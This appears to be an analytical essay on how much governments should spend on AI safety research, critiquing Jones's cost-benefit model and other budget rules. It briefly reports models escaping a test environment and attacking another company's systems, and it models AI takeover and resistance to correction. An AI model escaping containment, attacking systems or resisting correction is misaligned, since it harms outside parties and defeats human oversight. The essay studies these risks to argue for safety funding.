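If companies don't bear the harm they cause, the obvious remedy is to make them liable for it. Suppose courts held the developer in the example liable for the whole $100 billion, but it had only $20 billion. Cutting the chance of disaster by one percentage point would reduce its expected payout by $200 million, so it would have a financial reason to spend $100 million on the research.

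Liability gives developers too little incentive to prevent larger disasters. If the project instead cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected benefit to society would still be $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than its $20 billion, so the research would reduce its expected loss by only $20 million. After a disaster that ended civilisation, there would be no court to sue in.

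Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, estimates that one company can get at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance. The largest technology companies could pay a claim of that size, but it might bankrupt many start-ups. This assessment relies on start-up valuations from early 2025, which are probably too low now. Victims would also have to prove their case. Bengio and colleagues note that harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is divided among the developer, the businesses that adapt the model and the people who use it.

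Trout's preferred remedy is compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer that the AI companies own jointly. The insurer could fund safety research for all of them, so no company could leave the others to pay for it. But it would have little reason to fund speculative work on systems unlike the ones its members sell, so Trout concludes that "public grants remain essential".

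Governments can also set minimum safety standards. In Tsoy's model, these raise investment in safety, though strict ones reduce profits and might drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one business customer, weak rules made safety worse, but this effect does not appear in Tsoy's. Enforcing a standard requires a way to measure compliance. Regulators of mature safety-critical industries can often demand a stated level of reliability, but Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists can't yet give such assurances for AI systems. Someone has to pay for the research that would make a strict standard enforceable, and that research has the same free-rider problem as other safety research.

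There are cheaper ways to encourage private research. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of priorities in AI reliability and security, suggests that governments publish lists of neglected topics, offer tax incentives, and write research commitments into wider agreements with companies. A published list costs almost nothing and may help donors who don't know where the gaps are. A tax incentive costs public money too, and leaves the choice of project to a company with little reason to choose the work that protects outsiders. (A levy on AI companies would do the reverse, with companies paying and a public body choosing.)

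### The argument put to Congress

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company's systems. In response, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, which calls for federal funding of what it terms assurance science, including interpretability, robustness and alignment. ARI argues that market pressure, rivalries between executives and competition between countries push companies towards more capable models, while the research needed to make them reliable is slow and its returns uncertain. It says philanthropy is too limited to fill the gap, and cites the NIH and the Human Genome Project as precedents for public investment.

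The incident illustrates harm to an outsider, but OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to prevent a repeat. The NIH precedent supports ARI's claim that public money need not displace private money, subject to the reservations above about medicine. ARI's further claim that only the federal government can fund the work at the necessary scale is harder to accept, because the largest AI companies could easily afford it. ARI's argument from incentives is stronger, since these companies lack a sufficient reason to spend on everyone's behalf.

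ARI recommends that Congress pass the Reliable AI Research Act as a first step. ARI also asks Congress to appropriate money for the research programmes, not just set them up.

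## How much spending does cost-benefit analysis justify?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, produced the best-known cost-benefit estimate, which is that the United States should spend about 16 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP) every year for a decade to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The estimate rests on a mismatch of units, and with the units corrected, Jones's baseline assumptions justify no spending. Spending is justified again if the risk over ten years is above about 2.4 per cent, if people give some weight to future generations, or if research lowers the risk much more cheaply than Jones assumes. The cost of lowering the risk matters most for the budgets that governments are considering, and nobody has measured it.

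### From Covid to the value of a life

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent. Americans responded by limiting their economic activity, and the country lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as a result. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

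Jones does not rely heavily on this comparison, and concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody showed 4 per cent to be the right amount. The two figures also can't be used to work out how many lives the lost output saved, because the deaths occurred despite the precautions. In an earlier model, Jones and two colleagues estimated that Americans would have paid 28 per cent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent.

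The main argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of dying. American GDP per person is about $86,000, so removing a 1 per cent extinction risk would be worth more than a year's GDP. Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5 per cent of GDP a year. This is the most that people would pay to remove the whole risk. Jones built the model to work out how much they should pay, which also depends on how far the money would reduce the risk.

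### The model

The model has one representative person, who divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. The first period lasts *T* years. At the end of it AI either causes extinction or doesn't, and the danger is then over. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) · β*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here *u*(*c*) is the utility, or satisfaction, that the person gets from consumption. *V* is the utility of the rest of the person's life if everyone survives, and β discounts it because it comes later. The probability of extinction, δ(*x*), falls as spending rises:

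δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · exp(−α*Nx*)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Unlimited spending would remove a fraction φ of it, leaving (1 − φ)δ₀. *N* is the number of people who each spend *x*, and α measures how effective their spending is. Jones sets both *N* and income *y* to 1, so *x* is the share of income spent on safety.

Under the exponential form, each equal increase in spending removes the same proportion of the remaining removable risk. In the baseline, half of a 1 per cent risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable part. That spending would therefore lower the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent, and spending the same amount again would lower it to 0.625 per cent.

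At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good in safety as it would in consumption. Economists call this the first-order condition:

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) · β*V*

The left side is the utility lost by consuming slightly less. The right side is the reduction in extinction risk that the same money buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones assumes that *u*′(*c*) equals *c* to the power −θ, with θ = 2, so a person who has given up half their consumption values the next dollar four times as much as before. This keeps the model's optimal spending from reaching nearly all of consumption.

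| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| *V*/*u*′ | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| *T* | Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5 to 20 |
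| θ | How fast extra consumption loses its value | 2 | Fixed |
| β | Discount factor | 0.99 to the power *T* | Fixed |
| *W*F | Value placed on future generations | 0 | Fixed |

Two of these values need converting before they go into the model. Jones derives α from ξ with the formula α*N* = −*T* · ln(1 − ξ), which gives 6.93 at baseline. The 180 is $10 million divided by average consumption of $56,000 a year. It applies to a 40-year-old with 40 years to live, who will have only 30 left when the danger comes, so Jones reduces it by a quarter. Discounting at 1 per cent a year then lowers it to about 122, which is called *v* below.

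Putting these into the first-order condition gives

exp(α*x*) = α · φδ₀ · *v* · (1 − *x*)²

At baseline, α · φδ₀ · *v* is 6.93 × 0.005 × 122, or about 4.2. Both sides equal about 3 when *x* is 0.158, which gives Jones's headline result of 15.8 per cent of GDP a year.

### What Jones reports

At baseline, the optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which removes two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers the chance of extinction from 1 to 0.67 per cent. Halving the initial risk to 0.5 per cent lowers the optimum to 8.3 per cent of GDP. Jones also varied the other assumptions one at a time, and the optimum stayed above 5 per cent of GDP in every case.

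Since nobody knows the right values, Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the runs and zero in 33.1 per cent, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When the extinction risk could be as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP.

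These figures are from the January 2025 draft and have hardly changed since. Jones's March draft repeats them, as do the slides from August 2025, with the same calibration. The abstract of the published chapter keeps the claim that at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, still reports an average of slightly more than 8 per cent and puts 1 per cent of GDP at over $310 billion a year. In May 2026 Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, called a smaller figure "easy to justify": $100 billion a year, a third of 1 per cent of GDP.

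### A mismatch of units

The headline result conflicts with Jones's own starting point, which values a life at $10 million. At that value, eliminating a 1 per cent risk is worth about 1.2 years of GDP per person. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of GDP and removes only a third of the risk, so nobody who valued their life at $10 million would agree to it.

The cause is a mismatch in units of time. A period lasts ten years, so *x* is a share of ten years' income, and α correctly counts ten years of accumulated spending, but the value of life is measured in single years. The formula treats 180 years of consumption as 180 ten-year periods, which in effect values a life at $100 million. Jones does shorten the person's remaining life to allow for the ten-year wait, but that adjustment doesn't change the units.

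Dividing *v* by *T* corrects this, and the *T* then cancels against the one inside α. The first dollar of spending is worthwhile only if

−ln(1 − ξ) · φδ₀ · *v* > 1

At baseline the left side is 0.69 × 0.005 × 122, or about 0.42. The first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety and each later dollar buys less, so the best budget is zero.

A simpler calculation confirms this. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the extinction risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, with no discount for age or delay, that is worth $25,000 to each person, but the spending costs each person $86,000.

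This correction and all corrected figures below are new calculations from Jones's published parameters. Neither economist whose comments on the paper appear later in this section raises the point. The table applies the correction to the cases in the March draft.

| Change from the baseline | Jones's optimum, share of GDP a year | Benefit of the first dollar, corrected | Corrected optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
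| None | 15.8% | $0.42 | 0 |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 | 0 |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 | 0 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | $0.17 | 0 |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | $0.68 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | $0.14 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | $0.98 | 0 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | $0.21 | 0 |
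| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 | 0 |
| Future generations count | 29.5% | $1.55 | About 5% |

The two remaining cases, in which Jones varies *T*, also give zero. With Jones's ranges, only about 15 per cent of the simulation runs would justify any spending, compared with 67 per cent in the original. If the risk could be as high as 10 per cent, about half would.

Even the corrected figures may be too high. The model has no investment or government, so it treats consumption and GDP as equal, although American GDP per person is about 50 per cent higher than consumption per person. Measuring the value of life against GDP would lower the baseline benefit of the first dollar spent from 42 cents to 27.

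### If the risk is higher

In the baseline, the correction cuts the value of survival to a tenth, so a tenfold increase in the risk exactly offsets it. If the chance of extinction over the next ten years is 10 per cent, optimal spending after the correction is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, the same as Jones's original result for a 1 per cent risk. This spending would cost 1.6 years of GDP over the decade and lower the risk by 3.3 percentage points, a reduction worth about four years of consumption. Optimal spending falls to 8.3 per cent of GDP a year if the risk is 5 per cent, and to zero if the risk is below about 2.4 per cent.

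The answer therefore depends heavily on a probability about which experts disagree widely. The 2023 survey's median of 5 per cent is above the threshold, but the survey question set no time limit. The typical LEAP expert would probably be below the threshold, since they gave no more than a 5 per cent chance that even a tenth of humanity would die by 2050. Many of the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 would probably be above it, since only a tenth of their 25 per cent risk by 2100 would have to fall within the decade.

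*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a different model and finds that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk. This holds even with probabilities of 1 per cent, which the model uses to represent the estimates of Yann LeCun, one of the least worried AI experts. But Growiec and Prettner compare a risky future with one in which the payments are certain to remove the danger. They also assume, in their baseline, that AI would raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year, which makes the future that people might lose far richer than the present. A finance ministry can't buy complete safety, and it would have to decide whether such growth is plausible before using the figure.

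### What the first billions achieve

Jones defines the effectiveness of spending by what a whole year's GDP would achieve. US GDP is about $31 trillion, more than 100,000 times what all governments are known to spend on AI safety research in a year. The exponential formula then gives very pessimistic estimates of what smaller sums would achieve.

In the baseline, spending $31 billion, a thousandth of a year's GDP, lowers the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.99965 per cent. That may be right, but it follows from a guess about a much larger amount that nobody will ever spend on research. The first $31 billion might reduce the risk by more, for example by paying for methods of detecting deceptive models that later trillions could only refine.

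The same paper contains a much more optimistic assumption. Before introducing the exponential formula, Jones makes a rough estimate from the first-order condition. Writing *s* for the share of GDP spent on safety, it is

*s* / (1 − *s*) = elasticity × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The elasticity of 0.01 means raising safety spending by 1 per cent lowers the extinction risk by 0.01 per cent of its current level. If that were true at every level of spending, doubling a $100 million budget would lower a 1 per cent risk to about 0.993 per cent. The extra $100 million would then lower the risk by twenty times as much as $31 billion does under the exponential formula.

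The 1.8 per cent figure has the same problem with units, and correcting it for a ten-year period gives 0.18 per cent of GDP, or about $56 billion a year. It is also very uncertain. In slides from July 2025, Jones reaches the same 1.8 per cent with an elasticity ten times as high and a risk a tenth as large, but changing only one of these guesses would give a different result.

The next table keeps Jones's 1 per cent risk and the exponential form, and varies only the spending needed to halve the removable risk. Lower rows describe more effective research.

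| Cost of removing half of the removable risk | Corrected optimum, share of GDP a year | In the United States, a year | Share of the removable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year's GDP (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A tenth of a year's GDP | 2.0% | $630 billion | 75% |
| A hundredth | 0.54% | $167 billion | 98% |
| A thousandth | 0.09% | $27 billion | Over 99% |

As research becomes more effective, the best budget jumps from zero to hundreds of billions of dollars and then falls, because very effective research removes most of the danger at low cost. If $31 billion of research would eliminate half of the removable risk, the best budget is $27 billion a year. That is far below Jones's 1 per cent of GDP, but more than a hundred times what governments spend now.

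In the corrected model, the case for larger budgets depends on how much the next few billion dollars would achieve, which Jones's calibration does not address. The model therefore does not show that present budgets are large enough. Jones's figure of $100 billion a year is defensible when judged by what the spending would have to achieve. To be worthwhile, it would have to remove about 5.5 per cent of the removable risk over ten years, lowering the chance of extinction from 1 to about 0.97 per cent.

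Jones acknowledges the gap. The July slides list the evidence on the effectiveness of mitigation spending among the unanswered questions, and the May 2026 talk calls the simple version of the argument incomplete because it omits effectiveness. People who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse, and a commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a forum post about the paper, fears that a sudden $100 billion a year could do more harm than spending nothing. Jones's formula rules this out because in it the risk can only fall as spending rises. That assumption would fail if the money funded research that made models more capable without making them safer, or if a large programme funded the wrong people.

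### Future generations and foreigners

Jones's baseline model assumes a selfish person who places no value on anyone who will live later. In the altruistic version, the person also cares about a future population the same size as today's, and each future life is worth twice as much as a current one because it is just beginning. This raises optimal spending in the draft from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

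Jones describes this as tripling the value of survival. Reproducing the 29.5 per cent takes a slightly larger increase, because a person born after the danger has passed doesn't lose ten years of life while waiting for it. The corrected optimum is about 5 per cent of GDP with that larger increase and about 2.7 per cent with an exact tripling. Either way, this is the only one of Jones's cases in which the corrected optimum is above zero, so the claim that selfishness alone is enough to justify spending no longer holds at the baseline values.

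Governments spend money on saving lives abroad, which suggests that voters care somewhat about strangers. One way to extend the model is to infer from foreign aid budgets how much they care, and then count the roughly 8 billion people whom safety research would protect. This roughly doubles the simple estimate of 1.8 per cent. But doubling the value of survival in the corrected baseline would raise the first dollar's benefit to only 85 cents.

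A government that cares about strangers could also spend the money on other ways of helping them. The first commenter on the forum post notes that charities recommended by GiveWell, an organisation that compares charities, save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each. This is compatible with the $10 million figure, which is the most that Americans would pay, not the price of saving a life. But a government that wanted to save as many lives as possible worldwide would still compare prices. To match $5,000 a life, $31 billion of AI safety research would have to lower the chance that all 8 billion people die by about 0.08 percentage points.

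Longtermist philosophers give the future far more weight than Jones does. They argue that improving the long-term future is a moral priority, partly because so many people may live in it. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley warn that one prominent version of this argument would also require people alive today to accept extreme sacrifices. If a thousand future populations the size of today's are included in the corrected model, optimal spending is 68 per cent of GDP every year for a decade. No electorate would agree to that, and Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments cannot use the argument to guide catastrophe policy.

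They propose that governments use standard cost-benefit analysis instead, which they think already justifies spending much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Jones cites them as allies. The unit problem weakens the support that Jones's model gives their conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that model. A government can spend much more than it does now and still spend far less than 1 per cent of GDP, and a cheap project that lowers the risk slightly can pass a cost-benefit test even when a programme costing a year's GDP would fail it.

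### Whether extinction is the sum of its deaths

Governments use the $10 million figure to decide on car safety and air pollution rules, which each save a few lives in a large population. Using it for extinction assumes that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly more in reducing AI risk but doubts, based on evidence from asteroids, that governments behave as if they valued extinction this way.

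In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed the asteroid's path. Chevalier puts the yearly risk of an asteroid destroying all or much of the United States at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that the American programme has halved it. Over ten years, that reduces the risk by 12 in a million, for a total cost of at most $3 billion. With 340 million Americans at risk, the programme costs about $0.75 million per expected life saved. The comparable figure in Jones's model, after the reduction for age, is $7.5 million.

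If society will pay only $0.75 million per life in the face of extinction, AI safety spending is much harder to justify. At baseline, the first dollar spent would produce 4 cents of benefit, and the extinction risk would have to exceed about 24 per cent for any spending to be worthwhile.

That reading depends on uncertain assumptions. A low price per life shows a low willingness to pay only if another $3 billion would have bought as much safety again. If the first few missions achieved most of the possible risk reduction, the programme was a bargain. Chevalier assumes constant returns to make the calculation, and admits that relaxing this assumption would raise the figure, though probably not to the usual $10 million. The result also depends on a guess about how far the risk has fallen.

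Chevalier offers several explanations for the low spending. People may truly consider extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths it would cause, or they may find very small probabilities hard to judge. The second explanation seems more likely, given that only 9 per cent of Americans surveyed in 2023 thought NASA should do no work on asteroid defence. It is also more troubling for AI, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, but voters have no comparable way to check an expert's opinion about AI. Countries can also free ride on one another's asteroid defence, and only the United States and Europe spend a meaningful amount on it.

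### What the money would buy

Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praises Jones for taking on an important question with little data, but questions nearly every part of the set-up. Covid deaths were easy to identify and people knew what the precautions cost, whereas both the AI catastrophe and the investment against it are vague. Lashkari suggests climate change as a closer parallel, since the United States already spends between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent of GDP on limiting it, though its trends are more predictable and its damage is more concrete than AI's. And some outcomes that people might call existential, such as the concentration of political power or the loss of meaningful work, would not kill anyone, so they can't be priced using the value of a statistical life.

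A more technical objection is that Jones's θ of 2 is too high. Studies of how the value people place on their own lives rises with income suggest a θ between 0.3 and 0.8. With a lower θ, the harm from each further cut in consumption grows more slowly, which favours more spending. In the corrected model with a 10 per cent risk, changing θ from 2 to 0.5 raises the optimum from 15.8 to about 19 per cent of GDP. The change makes no difference at baseline, where even the first dollar is not worth spending.

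Jones also assumes that people know the probability of extinction, or at least can average over the possible values. Lashkari points out that many people dislike this kind of ambiguity and would rather prepare for the worst case. Suppose a minister believes that the ten-year risk is somewhere between 0.1 and 10 per cent. Planning for the top of that range justifies spending 15.8 per cent of GDP, while planning for anything in its bottom fifth justifies no spending. But if the worst case includes the possibility that research achieves nothing, the same caution would lead the minister to decide against spending.

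The hardest of Lashkari's objections to fix is that safety spending may not be separable from AI development. In Jones's model, a person can buy safety without affecting how fast AI advances or how rich it makes the economy. In practice, most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. A rule that delays a dangerous AI system also delays its medical uses, and Jones's model doesn't count that loss. Jones suggests paying for safety research with a tax on specialised AI chips, and that tax would itself slow development.

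The lost benefits could be large. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked what one-time chance of extinction people should accept in return for growth of 10 per cent a year. The least cautious people would accept 33 per cent, and more cautious people 2 per cent or less. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even very cautious people would accept about 25 per cent. On those assumptions, a safety programme that delayed the cures for a long time could lead to more deaths than it prevented. A programme that made AI safe enough to use in hospitals sooner would be worth more than the model estimates.

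Finally, the person in Jones's model makes one spending decision for the whole decade. Lashkari proposes a model in which people decide repeatedly and learn about the danger as they go. A government could then spend a few billion dollars, measure what the research achieved, and raise or cut the budget. Early spending would be worth more than its direct effect on the risk, because it would also provide the missing estimate of how effective the research is. Such a trial can justify a budget even where optimal spending in the corrected model is zero, if the results arrive in time to use them.

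## What do other ways of setting a budget suggest?

Other ways of setting a budget give figures from a few hundred million dollars to more than $16 trillion a year. A rule that reserves a third of AI research money for safety and a comparison with government spending on other dangers both suggest roughly $1 billion to $3 billion a year for the United States. That is at least four times the total of all governments' published AI safety budgets, but neither method accounts for how dangerous AI is.

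### How much harm the money would have to prevent

In a break-even analysis, researchers start with a budget and calculate how much harm it would have to prevent to be worth spending. In October 2025 RAND published a report on what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026), which the debate website Society Speaks summarises, applies break-even analysis to a large national research programme under various assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

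Take a programme that costs $10 billion. At $10 million a life, it pays for itself if it saves 1,000 lives on average. If the danger is the death of all 340 million Americans, the programme has to lower the chance of that by about 3 in a million. Smaller disasters require much larger reductions:

| Disaster | Loss to the United States | Fall in probability that repays $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion of damage, no deaths | $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
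| A million deaths | $10 trillion | 0.1 points |
| Death of a tenth of the population | $340 trillion | 0.003 points |
| Death of the whole population | $3,400 trillion | 0.0003 points |

The test in the top row is demanding. LEAP's experts gave only about a 16 per cent chance to an event that could be much smaller happening by the end of 2031, so a programme that had to repay its cost by then would need to remove most of the risk. The test in the third row is much easier. The same experts see a 1 per cent chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 if it improves slowly, and the programme would need to remove only 1/340 of that risk.

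This method is attractive because nobody has to agree on the total risk, but someone still has to judge whether the programme would achieve the required reduction, and people can't intuitively grasp the difference between 3 in a million and 3 in 10 million. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, $10 billion would lower the extinction risk by about 1 in a million, so the programme would fail the test, but it would pass easily if research were ten times as effective.

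Passing the test also doesn't show that $10 billion is the right amount. If the first $2 billion produced all the benefit, the whole programme could still break even, although the other $8 billion would be wasted. A government would have to repeat the test for each addition to the budget.

The size of the loss is also uncertain, but a government could improve the estimate fairly cheaply. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This exercise would improve the figures in the middle column of the table, but it would not measure how far research can lower the probabilities.

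Research might also pay for itself without preventing any catastrophe. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects frequent smaller accidents because companies are adding AI agents to systems already too complex for anyone to foresee how failures will combine. Earlier RAND work that Jackson cites describes plausible incidents costing from millions to billions of dollars. If such incidents cost the United States $20 billion a year (an invented figure) and research cut that by 5 per cent, the savings would cover $10 billion of research spending in ten years.

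Companies would achieve some of that saving without a public programme, since many of the accidents would hurt their own customers, so only the rest counts as the programme's benefit. Some accidents may also be unavoidable. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some failures will happen in tightly connected systems however good the safety devices are. For these failures, spending on quick recovery may do more good than spending on prevention.

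### A third of the research budget

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They based this figure on a judgement about balance, not on an estimate of the risk or of what the money would achieve. At the time they put safety's share of AI publications at 1 to 3 per cent, as *The Economics of p(doom)* notes, so any figure near a third would have meant a very large change.

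For the US government, a third is not an enormous sum. It invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A third of that is $1.1 billion. If the government instead kept all its existing research and added safety projects until they made up a third of the larger total, it would need about $1.65 billion of new money, assuming that none of the existing work counts as safety research.

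*Trust Issues*, an analysis of the NSF's AI funding by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), found that about 6 per cent went to robustness, 2 per cent to interpretability, 2 per cent to fairness and about 5 per cent to privacy. The NSF would have to more than double its spending on these areas to reach a third if all four count as safety research, or quadruple its spending on robustness and interpretability if only those count. FAS also suggests considering trustworthiness in every AI grant application. This could raise the share without a separate budget, but it could also encourage applicants to describe ordinary projects as safety work.

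The rule's main weakness is that it ties the amount to how much a government spends on AI research, whatever the danger. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body advising Congress, wanted non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026. If Congress had agreed, a third would now be almost $11 billion instead of $1.1 billion, although companies would still produce the most capable models. Private investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, so $1.1 billion is about 1 per cent of the investment that public safety research would have to keep up with.

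The rule gives a larger figure when applied to companies. A third of OpenAI's research spending, at its 2025 pace, would be over $4 billion a year. A third of the round figure of $50 billion for all the leading companies would be about $17 billion, none of it public money.

A fixed share may still be a sensible commitment when nobody knows how well safety research will work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the fixed shares Gan tested, choosing one before learning how well safety research works does little harm, unless that research also makes models more capable. The source of the computing power matters too. In one version of the model, the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent if the lab goes ahead at full speed. Moving computing power from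 customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts it to 14 per cent. Taking some from capability research as well improves the result by less than a percentage point. These figures depend on Gan's calibration, but they suggest that a rule about research budgets may overlook the computing power that companies now sell, which is a large source of safety funding.

### What governments spend on other dangers

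Congress appropriated the following amounts for fiscal 2024:

| Danger | Recipient | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $0.9 billion |
| Air accidents | The Federal Aviation Administration's safety office | About $1.7 billion |
| Epidemics and biological attacks | Three programmes that develop, buy and store vaccines, drugs and supplies | About $2.8 billion |

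The comparison with nuclear power is popular because one accident can damage a whole industry. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, told Congress in 2023 that a major AI accident could make the United States lose its lead, much as nuclear accidents set back the acceptance of nuclear power. The nuclear regulator's budget is a better guide to the cost of licensing AI companies than to the cost of finding out how to make their systems safe. Most of it pays for licensing and inspecting reactors whose designs engineers understand well, and the regulator recovers most of it in fees from the industry.

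Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and change later aircraft. AI safety researchers can learn from accidents with chatbots and agents in the same way, but not from a disaster that nobody survives. Aviation safety spending also protects passengers from a risk that is now very small, so a government that spent the same amount on AI safety would be assuming that the two dangers need similar effort.

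Epidemics are the closest of the three in scale, and history gives some idea of how often they occur. However, Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans even though all three programmes already existed. Jones and two colleagues estimate that Americans would have given up 28 per cent of a year's consumption to avoid it, which is roughly 2,000 times what the programmes receive in a year. If governments spend too little on pandemics, setting the AI safety budget to match would repeat the mistake.

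Scaling spending to the size of the risk gives a much larger budget. Chevalier's figures for asteroids imply that the United States spends at most $3 billion over ten years on a danger with a 24 in a million chance of destroying all or much of the country in that time. A 1 per cent chance of extinction from AI over a decade would be about 400 times as large. Proportional spending would be $125 billion a year, or $12.5 billion if the risk were 0.1 per cent. This assumes that a dollar removes the same share of either risk. That may not hold, because engineers have already changed an asteroid's path, but nobody has shown how to control an AI system more capable than its makers.

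### What society would give up

*The Economics of p(doom)* puts a value on avoiding the danger altogether. Growiec and Prettner divide the danger into steps. AI that can do every economically valuable task arrives with probability *p*₁. If it arrives, it takes over society's main decisions with probability *p*₂. After a takeover, its goals conflict with people's from the start with probability *p*₃. If they don't, there is still a probability *p*₄ that the system will resist correction when its goals later turn out to be wrong. The chance of doom is

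*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If each step has an even chance, the total is 19 per cent.

The payment is the share of consumption that people would give up every year, forever, to replace a risky takeover with a safe one. In the main case the economy grows by 30 per cent a year after the takeover, compared with 1.75 per cent without one, and people discount the future by 3 per cent a year. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, the share that people would pay to remove an immediate extinction risk *p* works out as

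1 − exp(−*p*(ln *C* + *g*/ρ))

Here *g* is the growth rate, ρ is the discount rate, and *C* is consumption at the time of the takeover, measured as a multiple of the level below which people die. For a 10 per cent risk, people would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption, or about $16.5 trillion a year in the United States. For an immediate 1 per cent risk and a further 1 per cent risk fifty years later, they would give up 25 per cent, or $4.7 trillion.

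These figures assume that the takeover is certain and happens now. Growiec and Prettner link the smaller risks to Yann LeCun's views, but their own illustration of those views gives a takeover only a 0.5 per cent chance. Including that probability reduces the payment from 25 per cent of consumption to about 0.14 per cent, or $27 billion a year. This is still more than a hundred times governments' published AI safety budgets, so the claim that society spends too little still holds, provided that research can remove most of the risk for less than that amount.

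The published results also depend on a less visible assumption about *C*, which must be about 47,000 to reproduce them. At that value, an American who consumes $56,000 a year would die only if consumption fell to about $1.20 a year, which makes survival look extremely valuable compared with any gain in income. If the threshold were a hundredth of present consumption, or about $1.50 a day, people would give up 77 per cent of consumption to remove the 10 per cent risk. Adding ordinary growth of 1.75 per cent would lower that to about 40 per cent.

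The same assumption has a larger effect on the model's other result, the extinction risk that people should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| θ | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (preferred) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When θ is above 1, satisfaction has an upper limit. With *C* at 47,000 and θ at 1.5, people already have more than 99 per cent of the maximum, so even explosive growth can add almost nothing. With the threshold at a hundredth of present consumption, they have 90 per cent of the maximum, and the acceptable risk rises from 0.28 per cent to about 6 per cent. The 6 per cent figure and the other adjusted figures are new calculations from the model's published formulas. Growiec and Prettner warn that their results are extremely sensitive to attitudes to risk. A government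 should therefore not use 0.28 per cent as a safety standard.

### Proposals and their prices

Actual proposals are much smaller. New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the federal government coordinate investments of $1.5 billion over five years in systems that combine machine learning with explicit logical rules. It argues that today's most versatile models are not becoming reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the programme would repay its cost by preventing 150 deaths, about as many as in one airliner crash. That is plausible if its results reach hospitals or transport. But the $300 million a year would fund only one approach, and a government that doubts the approach has no reason to base its budget on that figure.

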